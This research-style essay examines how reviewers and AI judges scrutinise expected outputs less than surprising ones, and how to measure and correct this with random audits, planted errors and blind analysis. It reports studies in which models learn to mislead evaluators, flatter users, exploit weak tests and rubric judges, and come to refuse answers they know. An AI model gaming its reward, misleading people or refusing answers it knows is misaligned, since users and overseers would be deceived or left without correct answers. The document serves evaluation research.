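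The programming setup comes closest to training a model against shallow checks. Evaluators in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of a problem's roughly 34 tests on average. The trained model wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests, and its code was harder to read. Because the checks were equally shallow for every program, the experiment shows the effect of weak scrutiny rather than asymmetric scrutiny.

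Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious problems in the code and described them in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward model received none of the story, and the model in training received so little of it that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. When a model can't find the right answer, it can increase its reward only by sounding convincing.

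Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two story setups with the full text, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the text again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result also seems to have depended on the older model. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the programming experiment, where the code had cut off about a third of the problems.

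Wen's team replied that they limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators face similar limits. That may be true of some evaluators, but it doesn't explain why the model couldn't read the story. The story results are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The critics do accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

A commercial release gives a less controlled example. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believes this and other changes together weakened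 the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. A trial with a small number of users went well, but like the new reward, it largely measured whether users liked the answers. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. The account is an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so it doesn't establish how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

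### Training against judges with known blind spots

Experiments with AI judges can isolate the effect of particular errors. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) ran 814 training runs in which small models answered factual questions from memory or replied "I don't know" for half a point. When they made the judges strict enough to discourage guessing, the judges often rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire.

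One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers of this kind. The model trained with that judge, Llama-3.1-8B, then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before training, even though none of these questions had appeared in training. It still named the capitals of nearly all present-day countries. When the researchers blocked "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so training had not erased most of this knowledge.

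To test whether those few verdicts were responsible, Yue and Vance copied a judge's verdicts and changed only the 12. The model refused 5% of questions about former capitals it had known when they accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when they rejected them all. Using the majority verdict of five judges did not prevent the loss, because the judges shared the doubt.

The effect of a lenient judge accepting wrong answers carried over to new questions much less. Judges accepted wrong answers from the models they had trained more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on the training questions and 3 points on new ones. For the reward example, this suggests that accepting a particular wrong answer mostly affects that question, while rejecting right answers of a recognisable kind can teach a general habit. In this experiment, the habit was refusing to answer rather than giving the answer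 the judge expected. The judges also gave every answer the same quick yes-or-no assessment, so the unevenness was in their verdicts, not in how closely they checked.

A type of wrong answer that the checker accepts can spread if the model can give it on any question. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic using a checker with planted errors. When the checker accepted answers that were close to correct, the models stopped improving early. They did worse when it accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, even though it then accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. Reviewers who overlook small errors only when those errors favor the result they hope for create a similar one-sided reward.

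Most false rejections in that study only slowed learning. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. The rejections in Yue and Vance's experiment may have done more lasting harm because they depended on the subject of the question, which a model can't change the way it can change its wording.

A model can also agree with the user on almost any question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against AI judges whose instructions emphasised or suppressed one of 20 values, such as supportiveness. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." After 1,000 training steps, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases when the instructions emphasised the value and 36.9% when they suppressed it. The gap grew steadily from 0.3 points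 at step 10. Emphasis led to more inappropriate agreement than suppression for all 20 values, but the researchers had chosen those values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. With randomly chosen values, emphasis increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

### Which steps have evidence

The evidence is strongest for the later steps in the process, where researchers controlled the reward.

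| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reviewers check expected outputs less | Shown for some arguments and medical results, but seldom measured for AI outputs |
| Wrong expected answers then pass more often than right surprising ones | Inferred, since the rates in the reward example are invented |
| Training makes the favoured answers more common | Shown with planted errors and selected instructions, mostly in small models |
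| The bias affects new questions | Shown for some kinds of question and answer, but weak for individual wrong answers |

Sharma and colleagues' ratings and OpenAI's withdrawn update fit this process, but they also fit a simpler one in which people reward agreement because they enjoy it. More checking could correct the bias in the reward if raters are missing errors, but not if they see the errors and prefer the answer anyway.

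### When tests and proofs replace the reviewer

Much of this problem disappears if a program can check every answer. Tests and proof checkers run the same way whether or not anyone expected the result. If every answer in the reward example received the same check, wrong but expected answers would pass 10% of the time and correct but surprising ones would pass 80% of the time, even if each check made mistakes as often as before. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect checker in one training step out of ten restored most of the lost progress in cases where a faulty checker had only stalled learning.

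Real tests still miss errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which a known wrong fix passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software problems. Someone who writes tests only for the failures they expect could also reintroduce their own blind spots. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but that statement may not express what its author meant.

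Such gaps don't always do much damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small model on 250 short programming tasks, using either about three tests per task or about 105. The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but on new tasks the two versions of the model differed by only 0.2 points. The untrained model already produced the same kinds of wrong program, and training did not make them more common. This agrees with Yue and Vance's finding that individual false acceptances seldom carry over. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might still learn to exploit the tests.

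Automatic checks are hardest to build where a good answer has many qualities, as in medical advice, open scientific questions and long-form writing. For these tasks, developers often use an AI judge with a *rubric*, a list of criteria an answer should meet. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared the verdicts of such judges with those of three stronger models. When a model was trained on medical questions with a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. The judge often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or merely covered the right topic.

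With a stronger judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. But when other strong models compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the ones the model gave before training. The trained model's answers covered more of the listed points, but they were less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

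## Testing a review process and estimating the errors it missed

A manager can test for asymmetric scrutiny by planting the same error in an output that reviewers expect and in one that surprises them. To estimate how many real errors have passed, the manager needs a *random audit*, a full check of randomly chosen outputs regardless of what the reviewer thought of them. Published audits of AI benchmarks often don't include a random audit, because they mostly re-examine answers that a model appeared to get wrong.

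### A test with planted errors

Suppose the mail-order firm tests its analysts by having each one review an AI system's report on whether a higher delivery fee changed the number of orders. Before showing the report, the firm asks each analyst how likely it is that orders fell, and most say very likely. The firm then randomly gives each analyst one of four versions of the report, each based on data made up to produce the result it shows.

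| Version | Telephone orders | Reported change in orders | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected and wrong | Left out | −4% | None |
| Surprising and wrong | Left out | +4% | None |
| Expected and right | Included | −4% | −4% |
| Surprising and right | Included | +4% | +4% |

Both wrong versions have the same mistake in the same line of the query, so the same check would expose it. Ferman and Finamor's recruitment test also recorded expectations first and randomised the result of a single mistake, but it had no versions without the mistake.

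The firm has to ask for the prior before the analyst sees the report, because people may misremember what they expected once they know the result. It also needs a prior from every analyst, because the +4% report is the expected one for someone who thought orders would rise. For an AI judge, the firm can estimate the prior by asking the question repeatedly without the report and counting the answers.

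The firm should record scrutiny, detection and verdict separately. It can measure scrutiny by logging how long each analyst spent and whether they opened the query. To measure detection, it should ask analysts to describe any fault they found, and count the error as found only if they mention the missing telephone orders. An analyst who rejects the +4% report because "fees don't raise orders" has not found the error. The form should ask about faults even when the analyst accepts the report, because some people notice a problem and let it pass. The verdict is whether the analyst accepted the report.

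The rejection rates for the right versions show whether surprise improves analysts' judgement or just makes them reject more. Suppose they reject 40% of the surprising wrong reports and 20% of the expected wrong ones. If they also reject 25% of the surprising right reports and 10% of the expected right ones, d′ is about 0.4 for both kinds, so surprise has changed only their threshold for rejecting a report. If they instead reject 10% of the right reports of both kinds, d′ is about 1.0 for surprising reports and 0.4 for expected ones, so they are better at judging the surprising ones.

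Surprising items may also be harder or easier to check for reasons unrelated to surprise. If a firm sorts its past outputs into expected and surprising ones, the surprising ones may contain more unusual products, messier data or larger errors. Using the same error in both versions removes most of this problem, but a rise in orders might still attract attention because rises are rare in the firm's reports. The firm can correct for this by varying the expectation as well as the result. Half of the analysts could first read about past fee increases that reduced orders, and the other half about fee increases that came with free returns and raised orders. Each version is then expected for one group and surprising for the other, so any difference in difficulty between the versions cancels out.

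A test with many errors in a row will make analysts suspicious, so the planted reports should be a small part of their ordinary work. The firm must remove these reports before anyone acts on them. If reviewers also see someone else's opinion of the work, the firm can vary that opinion separately and use Liu and Gao's measure to compare the effects of false reassurances and false alarms.

### How many reviews the test needs

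The smaller the difference, the more reviews it takes to find it. Researchers often aim for 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the difference is real. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of reviews needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. Telling 20% from 40% takes about 80 reviews of each wrong version. Telling 7.8% from 9.2%, the rates implied by Ferman and Finamor's combined estimate, takes about 6,200. With 400 reviews in each group, a simple comparison would have 80% power only if the detection rate rose from 7.8% to about 14%.

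Including the right versions increases the number of reviews needed. Suppose analysts reject 10% of right reports, surprising or not, and the firm wants to show that the rise from 20% to 40% occurs only for wrong ones. The firm would need about 115 reviews of each of the four versions, or 460 in all.

Few firms could run 12,400 reviews to measure a gap of 1.4 percentage points, but they may not need to. If analysts find only 10 of 100 planted errors, the detection rate is probably between 5% and 18%. The firm then knows that analysts miss most errors of this kind, whether or not the output is surprising.

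These figures assume that every review is independent. Ten reviews by one analyst contain less information than one review each by ten analysts. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which proposes a reporting standard for AI judges, recommends calculating uncertainty at the level of the unit researchers assigned to each condition. If the firm assigns each analyst to a single version for ten reviews, and reviews by the same analyst have a correlation of 0.1, it needs 1.9 times as many reviews. That raises the number in each group from 80 to about 150, done by 15 analysts.

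The same standard recommends confirming a result on new data if the researchers adjusted the setup after seeing earlier results. A firm that tries five review forms and keeps the one with the highest detection rate will probably overestimate how good that form is.

### Estimating errors from a partial check

Planted errors show how reviewers handle a particular mistake, but not how many mistakes the AI system makes. To estimate that, the firm needs to check real outputs, including some that nobody suspected.

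The reviewer in the earlier example again has 1,000 outputs, 100 of them surprising, and checks all 100 and finds 40 wrong. This time the reviewer also checks 45 of the 900 expected outputs, chosen at random, and finds 2 wrong. We assume for now that a check finds every error.

| | Outputs | Checked | Found wrong | Outputs represented by each check | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | 100 | 100 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
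| Expected | 900 | 45 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 145 | 42 | | 80 |

The raw error rate among checked outputs is 42 out of 145, or 29%. This is far too high as an estimate for all 1,000 outputs because the reviewer checked every surprising output but only one in twenty of the expected ones. Each checked expected output stands for 20, so the 2 errors found among them represent about 40. Adding the 40 errors found among the surprising outputs gives a weighted estimate of 80 errors, or 8%.

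Without the random audit, the reviewer would know only that 40 outputs were wrong and 60 were right. The error rate could be anywhere from 4%, if the other 900 were all right, to 94%, if they were all wrong. Checking the surprising outputs more thoroughly would not narrow that range.

This weighting is the same as the correction Begg and Greenes published in 1983 for verification bias, which occurs when only selected patients receive the definitive test. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and biopsies of 75 of those find 50 cancers. Biopsies of 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans find 5 more. Among the patients biopsied, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 cancers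 among patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, so the scan caught only 57%.

Surprise is like the scan in that example. Counting only the checked outputs, surprise seems to have identified 40 of 42 errors, or 95%, but the weighted estimate is 40 of 80, or 50%.

Medical researchers have often overlooked this problem. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980 found that 26% had verification bias the investigators had not recognised.

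A prostate cancer trial shows how much an audit of apparently normal cases can find. Doctors usually offer a biopsy when a blood test (PSA) or a physical examination looks abnormal, but this trial offered one to every man at the end. *Getting It Right* reports that more than half of the men found to have cancer in the placebo group had normal results on both tests throughout the seven years. Many prostate cancers grow slowly or not at all, so not all of the missed cases were harmful. An audit of AI outputs should likewise count the errors and record how serious each one is.

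### How uncertain the estimate is

The estimate of 8% depends heavily on the two errors in the random sample. Finding 2 errors in 45 checks is consistent with an error rate between about 0.5% and 15% among the expected outputs (a 95% confidence interval). The 900 expected outputs could therefore contain between about 5 and 136 errors, which would put the overall error rate between 4.5% and 18%. The share of all errors that were in the surprising outputs could be anywhere from 23% to 89%.

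A single error in the sample can change the estimate substantially. If the sample had contained one error instead of two, the estimated share of errors caught would have risen from 50% to 67%. With no errors, it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published example in a study of a test for cervical cancer. Of 435 participants, 122 received the definitive examination. These examinations found no cases that the test had missed, so the study reported that the test caught 100% of cases after correcting for verification bias. A single missed case would have lowered the corrected figure to 70%.

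A large total number of cases does not solve this, because the reliability of the corrected estimate depends mostly on how many errors turn up among the outputs that looked fine. Cronin and Vickers simulated screening 5,000 people and checking 10% of them, mostly those with high test scores. The corrected estimates of the test's accuracy varied about as much as estimates from a study that checked everyone but had only 100 participants. By contrast, a real study of a heart scan found 32 cases that the scan had missed, and changing that number to 25 or 40 moved the corrected detection rate by only 3 points from the reported 65%.

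If a reviewer checks n outputs at random and finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is the error rate p at which the chance of finding no errors in n checks, (1 − p)ⁿ, is about 5%. After 45 checks without an error, the limit is about 6.7%, which still allows for 60 errors among the 900 expected outputs. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 checks without an error.

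### When the checked outputs are not a random sample

The weighting works only if the reviewer checks a random sample of the expected outputs. If the reviewer chooses the 45, they may pick short, simple ones, and the estimate will be too low. If they check those that customers complained about, it will be too high. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) points out that researchers can't test this assumption with the data they have, because they would need the missing information to do so. A reviewer can avoid the problem by letting a computer choose the sample at random.

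Reviewers often use several criteria to choose what to check. A team might check all surprising outputs, half of the others that affect payments and 5% of the rest. It can still estimate the total number of errors if it records each output's chance of being checked, then counts each checked output that had a 5% chance as 20 outputs and each that had a 50% chance as 2. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a similar extension of Begg and Greenes' method to three screening tests.

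Another bias arises if reviewers use a weaker check for expected outputs. De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of whether patients who can fully straighten an injured elbow can safely go without an X-ray. Patients who couldn't straighten it had an X-ray, while most of those who could had only a phone call 7 to 10 days later. But 181 patients who could straighten their elbow also had an X-ray, and de Groot and colleagues used their results to estimate what X-rays would have shown for the rest. By this estimate, being able to straighten the elbow was less reliable at ruling out a fracture than the study had reported, and fell short of the 97% its researchers wanted. A team that recomputes its surprising outputs but only rereads a sample of the expected ones will likewise underestimate the errors in the expected ones.

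### Correcting for an AI judge's mistakes

An AI judge can read every output, which removes the problem of choosing a sample, but its verdicts contain errors of their own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to allow for them. If the judge accepts a share p of all outputs, the estimated share that are right is

(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

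where q₀ is the share of wrong outputs that the judge rejects and q₁ is the share of right outputs that it accepts. The two rates come from a *calibration set*, a sample of outputs that people have also judged.

If a judge rejects 70% of wrong outputs, accepts 90% of right ones, and accepts 60% of a system's outputs overall, the formula gives an accuracy of 50%. The judge makes this system look better than it is because it wrongly accepts more outputs than it wrongly rejects. The same judge would accept only 84% of outputs from a system that is right 90% of the time. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out at an accuracy of 75%. The two systems' acceptance rates differ by 24 points, while their accuracies differ by 40.

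The corrected figure is also less certain than the raw one. If the AI judge reads 1,000 outputs and the calibration set contains 100 right and 100 wrong outputs, the corrected estimate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. If people instead judged 200 randomly chosen outputs, the margin would be about 7 points, so the same number of human labels gives a more precise estimate without the AI judge. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches for seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena votes, and human judgement alone was more precise in every case for the same number of human labels. Their formula implies that a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong outputs must classify at least 85% of them correctly to improve on human judgement alone, even in the most favourable case.

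The correction assumes that the judge treats right and wrong outputs the same way in the calibration set as in the outputs under review. Lee and colleagues show that the share of right outputs can differ between the two sets without biasing the result. But if the judge detects surprising errors more often than unsurprising ones, both sets need the same mix of the two kinds of error.

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right, 160 are wrong in an expected way and 40 are wrong in a surprising way. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects 90% of the surprising errors but only half of the expected ones, so it accepts 804 answers in total. If the firm built its calibration set from errors that people had noticed, nearly all of them surprising, it would estimate q₀, the share of wrong answers the judge rejects, at 90%, and the correction would give an accuracy of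 88%. The true accuracy is 80%, which the uncorrected acceptance rate of 80.4% nearly matches by chance. A calibration set drawn at random from the same answers would put q₀ at about 58%, and the correction would then give about 80%.

Rates from planted errors have a similar weakness, because they measure how the judge handles those errors, and real ones may be harder to find.

### Benchmarks where only failures get a second look

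A benchmark is a set of tasks with an answer key or automatic tests. When a strong model fails a task it should be able to do, its developers have reason to suspect the key or the test, but they aren't surprised when it passes. If they correct only the apparent failures, the score can end up above the true figure because wrongly marked passes still count.

For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. The marking wrongly rejects 8 of the right answers and wrongly accepts 8 of the wrong ones, so the score is still 80. Experts then re-examine only the 20 answers marked wrong, find the 8 that are right and raise the score to 88, which is 8 points too high.

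Medical researchers use a version of this called *discrepancy analysis*, in which they compare a new test with an imperfect older one and use a further test to settle only the cases where the two disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that researchers are typically advised against it because the estimates are biased. Cleaning a dataset by rechecking only the labels that differ from a model's predictions has the same problem, since wrong labels that match the predictions stay in place.

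*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, although several of those 49 answers first appeared to be wrong. The experts who had written those problems rechecked their own solutions, found subtle errors, and agreed with Astra after correcting them. The paper's main text describes no similar recheck of answers marked right. How much that matters depends on how easily a wrong answer could be marked right.

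That probably had little effect on the score. The answers were numbers that nobody could easily guess, so a wrong answer would pass only if the expert had made a mistake leading to the same number. Some experts used AI tools to work out their solutions, which makes a shared mistake a little more likely. A recheck would also be slow. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a typical problem takes a world expert up to about a day without AI.

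*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives some direct evidence on this question from a larger audit, in which physicists reviewed six benchmarks. On four of them, the physicists looked only at questions where every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, 148 of the 152 cases they examined were due to faults in the question, the answer key or the marking. One automatic marker had given no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18.

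Ansari and colleagues removed faulty questions from these four benchmarks but looked for them only among the failures, so faulty questions that the model appeared to answer correctly could remain. On the other two benchmarks, they did not limit the audit to failures, and scores still rose sharply. On CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, the experts repaired 29 of the 50 questions and removed one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same marking procedure. One-sided checking therefore can't explain most of the improvement, at least on that benchmark.

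### Audits of software benchmarks

Wrong answers pass more easily in software, because tests miss some errors. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems and counts a problem as solved if a model's patch passes the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit by experienced engineers of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions.

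These roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. The audit did not cover 362 of the benchmark's problems, so it can't show how many of their tests accept wrong solutions. It is good evidence that the benchmark underrated models on the hardest problems, but it does not give an error rate for the whole benchmark in either direction.

Other researchers have examined the patches that passed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) warns that even patches that pass all of the developers' tests can be wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) summarises an audit of 877 passing patches from three AI systems. The auditors ran all of the developers' tests, rather than only those the benchmark used, and found that 68 of the patches were wrong. They also generated new tests to compare each patch's behaviour with the official fix's. These tests flagged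 260 patches, including 215 that the developers' tests had not caught.

A patch can differ from the official fix and still be correct. When the auditors examined 77 of the flagged patches by hand, they judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51. If those 77 are typical, between 11% and 31% of the 877 passing patches were wrong, depending on how many of the undecided ones were. This range excludes wrong patches that neither method flagged. A patch that makes the same mistake as the official fix will behave the same way, so comparing the two can't reveal the mistake.

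A later audit looked for both kinds of fault in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the tasks as potentially broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed problems in 200 tasks, and human engineers confirmed them in 249. OpenAI concludes that about 30% of the tasks are broken. That estimate is probably too low because it effectively counts the 445 unflagged tasks as sound. Checking a random 60 of those would have helped. If none were faulty, that would have put the fault rate among all 445 below about 5%.

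The two groups of auditors disagreed most about tests that are too weak to catch an incomplete solution. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Weak tests may be harder to notice because they leave no failure to investigate, while tests that are too strict reject good patches, which someone eventually investigates.

Benchmark auditors could avoid one-sided correction by also rechecking a random sample of the answers marked right, without telling the experts which answers had passed. In the 100-question example, they might recheck all 20 failures and a random 20 of the 80 passes. Suppose they found that 8 of the failures were right and 2 of the sampled passes were wrong. Because they sampled one in four passes, they would estimate that 8 of the 80 were wrong. The corrected score would be 80 + 8 − 8 = 80, which is the true score.

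## Changing the review so that expected outputs get checked

A small random audit should come first, because it catches some errors in expected outputs and lets reviewers estimate how many there are. Hiding results, choosing the checks in advance and planting errors can then make each check more thorough. Extra reviewers and automatic escalation help less than they seem to, because reviewers often share the errors that pass.

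### Random audits beside surprise-driven checks

The reviewer in the earlier example has 1,000 outputs and can do 100 full checks. Of the 100 surprising outputs, 40 are wrong, and of the 900 expected ones, 45 are wrong. A full check has a 90% chance of catching an error. The table shows the effect of moving some checks to randomly chosen expected outputs. Its last column gives the highest plausible error rate among expected outputs (with 95% confidence) if the random checks find no errors.

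| Surprising outputs checked | Expected outputs checked | Errors caught on average | Highest plausible error rate if none found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 36 | No limit |
| 90 | 10 | 33 | 29% |
| 80 | 20 | 30 | 15% |
| 70 | 30 | 27 | 11% |

Moving 20 of the original 100 checks to the audit lets about six more errors pass, at a cost of roughly $1,900. Adding 20 checks to the original 100 costs $400 and prevents about $270 of losses, for a net cost of about $130. A manager who can find the extra hours is therefore better off adding the audit than taking it out of the existing checks.

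One batch of 20 is too small to show much, but the reviewer can combine results across batches. After ten batches, the reviewer should have found about 9 errors if 5% of expected outputs are wrong and about 18 if 10% are. That difference is usually large enough to notice that the error rate has doubled, which records of surprising outputs would not show.

According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some tax returns because a risk score suggests underpaid tax, and about 15,000 a year through a stratified random sample. Auditors check the randomly selected returns almost line by line, while in the others they concentrate on specific issues. The IRS uses only the random audits to estimate how much tax people underpay and to train its risk score.

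Henderson and colleagues simulated different mixes using random-audit records from 2006 to 2014. For each year, a program chose 600 returns to audit from a set of more than 10,000, then estimated the average underpayment across the full set.

| How the program chose returns | Underpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
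| The same, with a 10% random share | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| At random, with better odds for risky returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

The 10% random share removed more than half of the bias and reduced the tax found by about 5%, though this reduction could be due to chance. The third method corrected for each return's chance of selection, much like the weighting in the previous section. Its estimates had almost no bias but varied widely.

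This evidence comes from tax returns, not AI outputs. Every method also began with two years of purely random audits, so even the first method had learned from random data. A team that has checked only surprising outputs would start with much less information.

Random audits can be unpopular because most of them find little. In the simulation, 53% of purely random audits changed the tax by less than $200, compared with 37% of audits selected only by predicted underpayment. In the AI example, about 19 of every 20 random checks would find nothing, which makes the audit tempting to cut in a busy month. The audit also fails if the auditor skims outputs that look fine or has the same misconception as the system.

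### Hiding the result until the method has passed

An auditor can still stop checking as soon as the result looks right, a habit Feynman described. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* explains that physicists can guard against this habit with *blind analysis*, in which they settle the method before they see the answer.

Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, gives an early example from a measurement of the electron's charge-to-mass ratio. The result depended on the angle between the electron source and the detector. The physicist, Dunnington, asked a machinist to choose an angle of around 340° and measured it accurately only when the analysis was ready to publish. Modern experiments often do the same job with software, which displays

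hidden value = s × true value + C,

where C is a secret random number and s is secretly +1 or −1.

Suppose the AI system at the mail-order firm calculates that orders fell by 4%, and the software secretly adds 7 points. The analyst sees +3% and can't tell from it whether the result is expected. If the analyst finds the missing telephone orders and the true figure becomes −1%, the display changes to +6%. The analyst can see that the correction matters but not whether it moved the result towards the expected answer. The software has to add the same secret number each time so that the analyst can compare runs.

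A recent example is *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025), which reports a measurement of the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Physicists outside the collaboration set the clock that timed the data slightly off its nominal rate and kept the setting secret. Five analysis groups also worked with their own secret offsets. According to the *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026), each group finished its analysis and had it independently reviewed before all of them switched to one shared secret offset. They could then compare results without knowing the answer. They found minor problems in two of the seven main analyses and fixed them before anyone knew the true result. The corrections were only a few parts per billion, against a total uncertainty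 of 139 parts per billion.

An AI review team could add an offset to hide the size and direction of a figure, or replace the names of two competing products with A and B. This would need a second person because, as Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* points out, one person has to hide the data while another designs the analysis. The software should also warn the reviewer about impossible values, because an absurd result is often the quickest sign of a bug and the offset would hide it.

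Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, argues that the evidence of bias in physics is too weak to justify the drawbacks of blinding. Blinding can make it harder to find errors and follow up unexpected results. In one experiment, the physicists had to remove the secret sign early to assess their errors properly. Golub also cites a group that missed a clear signal of a rare particle decay. However, that group was looking elsewhere because an earlier experiment had suggested the decay was far rarer, so the case is at least as good an example of expectations hiding a result.

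The drawbacks of blinding that Golub describes are probably smaller for a figure that takes twenty minutes to check than for an experiment that takes years. But Golub also quotes two supporters of blinding who concede that it may be impossible where people inspect events one by one. The same difficulty arises in annotation and in any summary or legal answer where the text is the result. The evidence for blinding comes from physics, and it is clearer about how to blind an analysis than about how many errors blinding prevents.

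### Committing to an answer or a list of checks

If a team can't hide the result, it can make reviewers write something down before showing it to them. Psychologists call this kind of measure *cognitive forcing*. Other versions make people wait for the AI system's explanation or question its advice before accepting it.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found in an experiment with 199 participants that three forcing designs reduced overreliance on AI advice more than simple explanations did. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. But forcing also made participants less likely to follow correct advice, and according to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), they ended up no better off than people with no AI. Forcing seems to have made participants more reluctant to accept any advice, more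 than it made them better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

Other attempts have failed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also cites five experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task. Making checks easier may therefore matter as much as making people think. For example, a review tool could show order totals for each sales channel beside the result.

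Writing down a guess is probably not enough. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment set a slider before they saw each of GPT-4's answers, and they still grew more confident in the wrong ones. A guess may even discourage checking, because someone who has just written "orders fell" will be reassured when the AI system gives the same answer. A list of checks avoids this problem, since it applies whether or not the answer matches the guess.

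*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of such a list. 214 people reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some first had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider how changing a step would affect the outcome, and some did both. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort, and doing both did not help further. Participants thought the question about changing a step was more useful, so managers shouldn't choose between prompts by asking reviewers which they prefer.

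The results for AI judges are much stronger. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used school mathematics answers from a model whose training had made its mistakes persuasive. A small judge told to recompute each answer still accepted 71.9% of the wrong ones. When it had to write its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the model's answer throughout.

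A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its rate of false acceptance can't exceed its own error rate. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems by itself, which sets a limit of 7%. It accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers, so the model's answer must have been influencing its working, despite the instruction to recompute.

This method needs a judge that can do the task. When Zhou used judges to pick the best of 16 programs, committing first made a larger judge's approval more accurate but a very small judge's slightly less accurate, because most of the small judge's own programs were wrong. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) warns that a judge confident in its own wrong answer will penalise right ones. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), AI judges shown a deliberately false solution sometimes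 gave correct answers almost no marks. Zhou's method also requires a final answer that a program can match exactly, and it adds the work of solving every problem.

### Planting known errors

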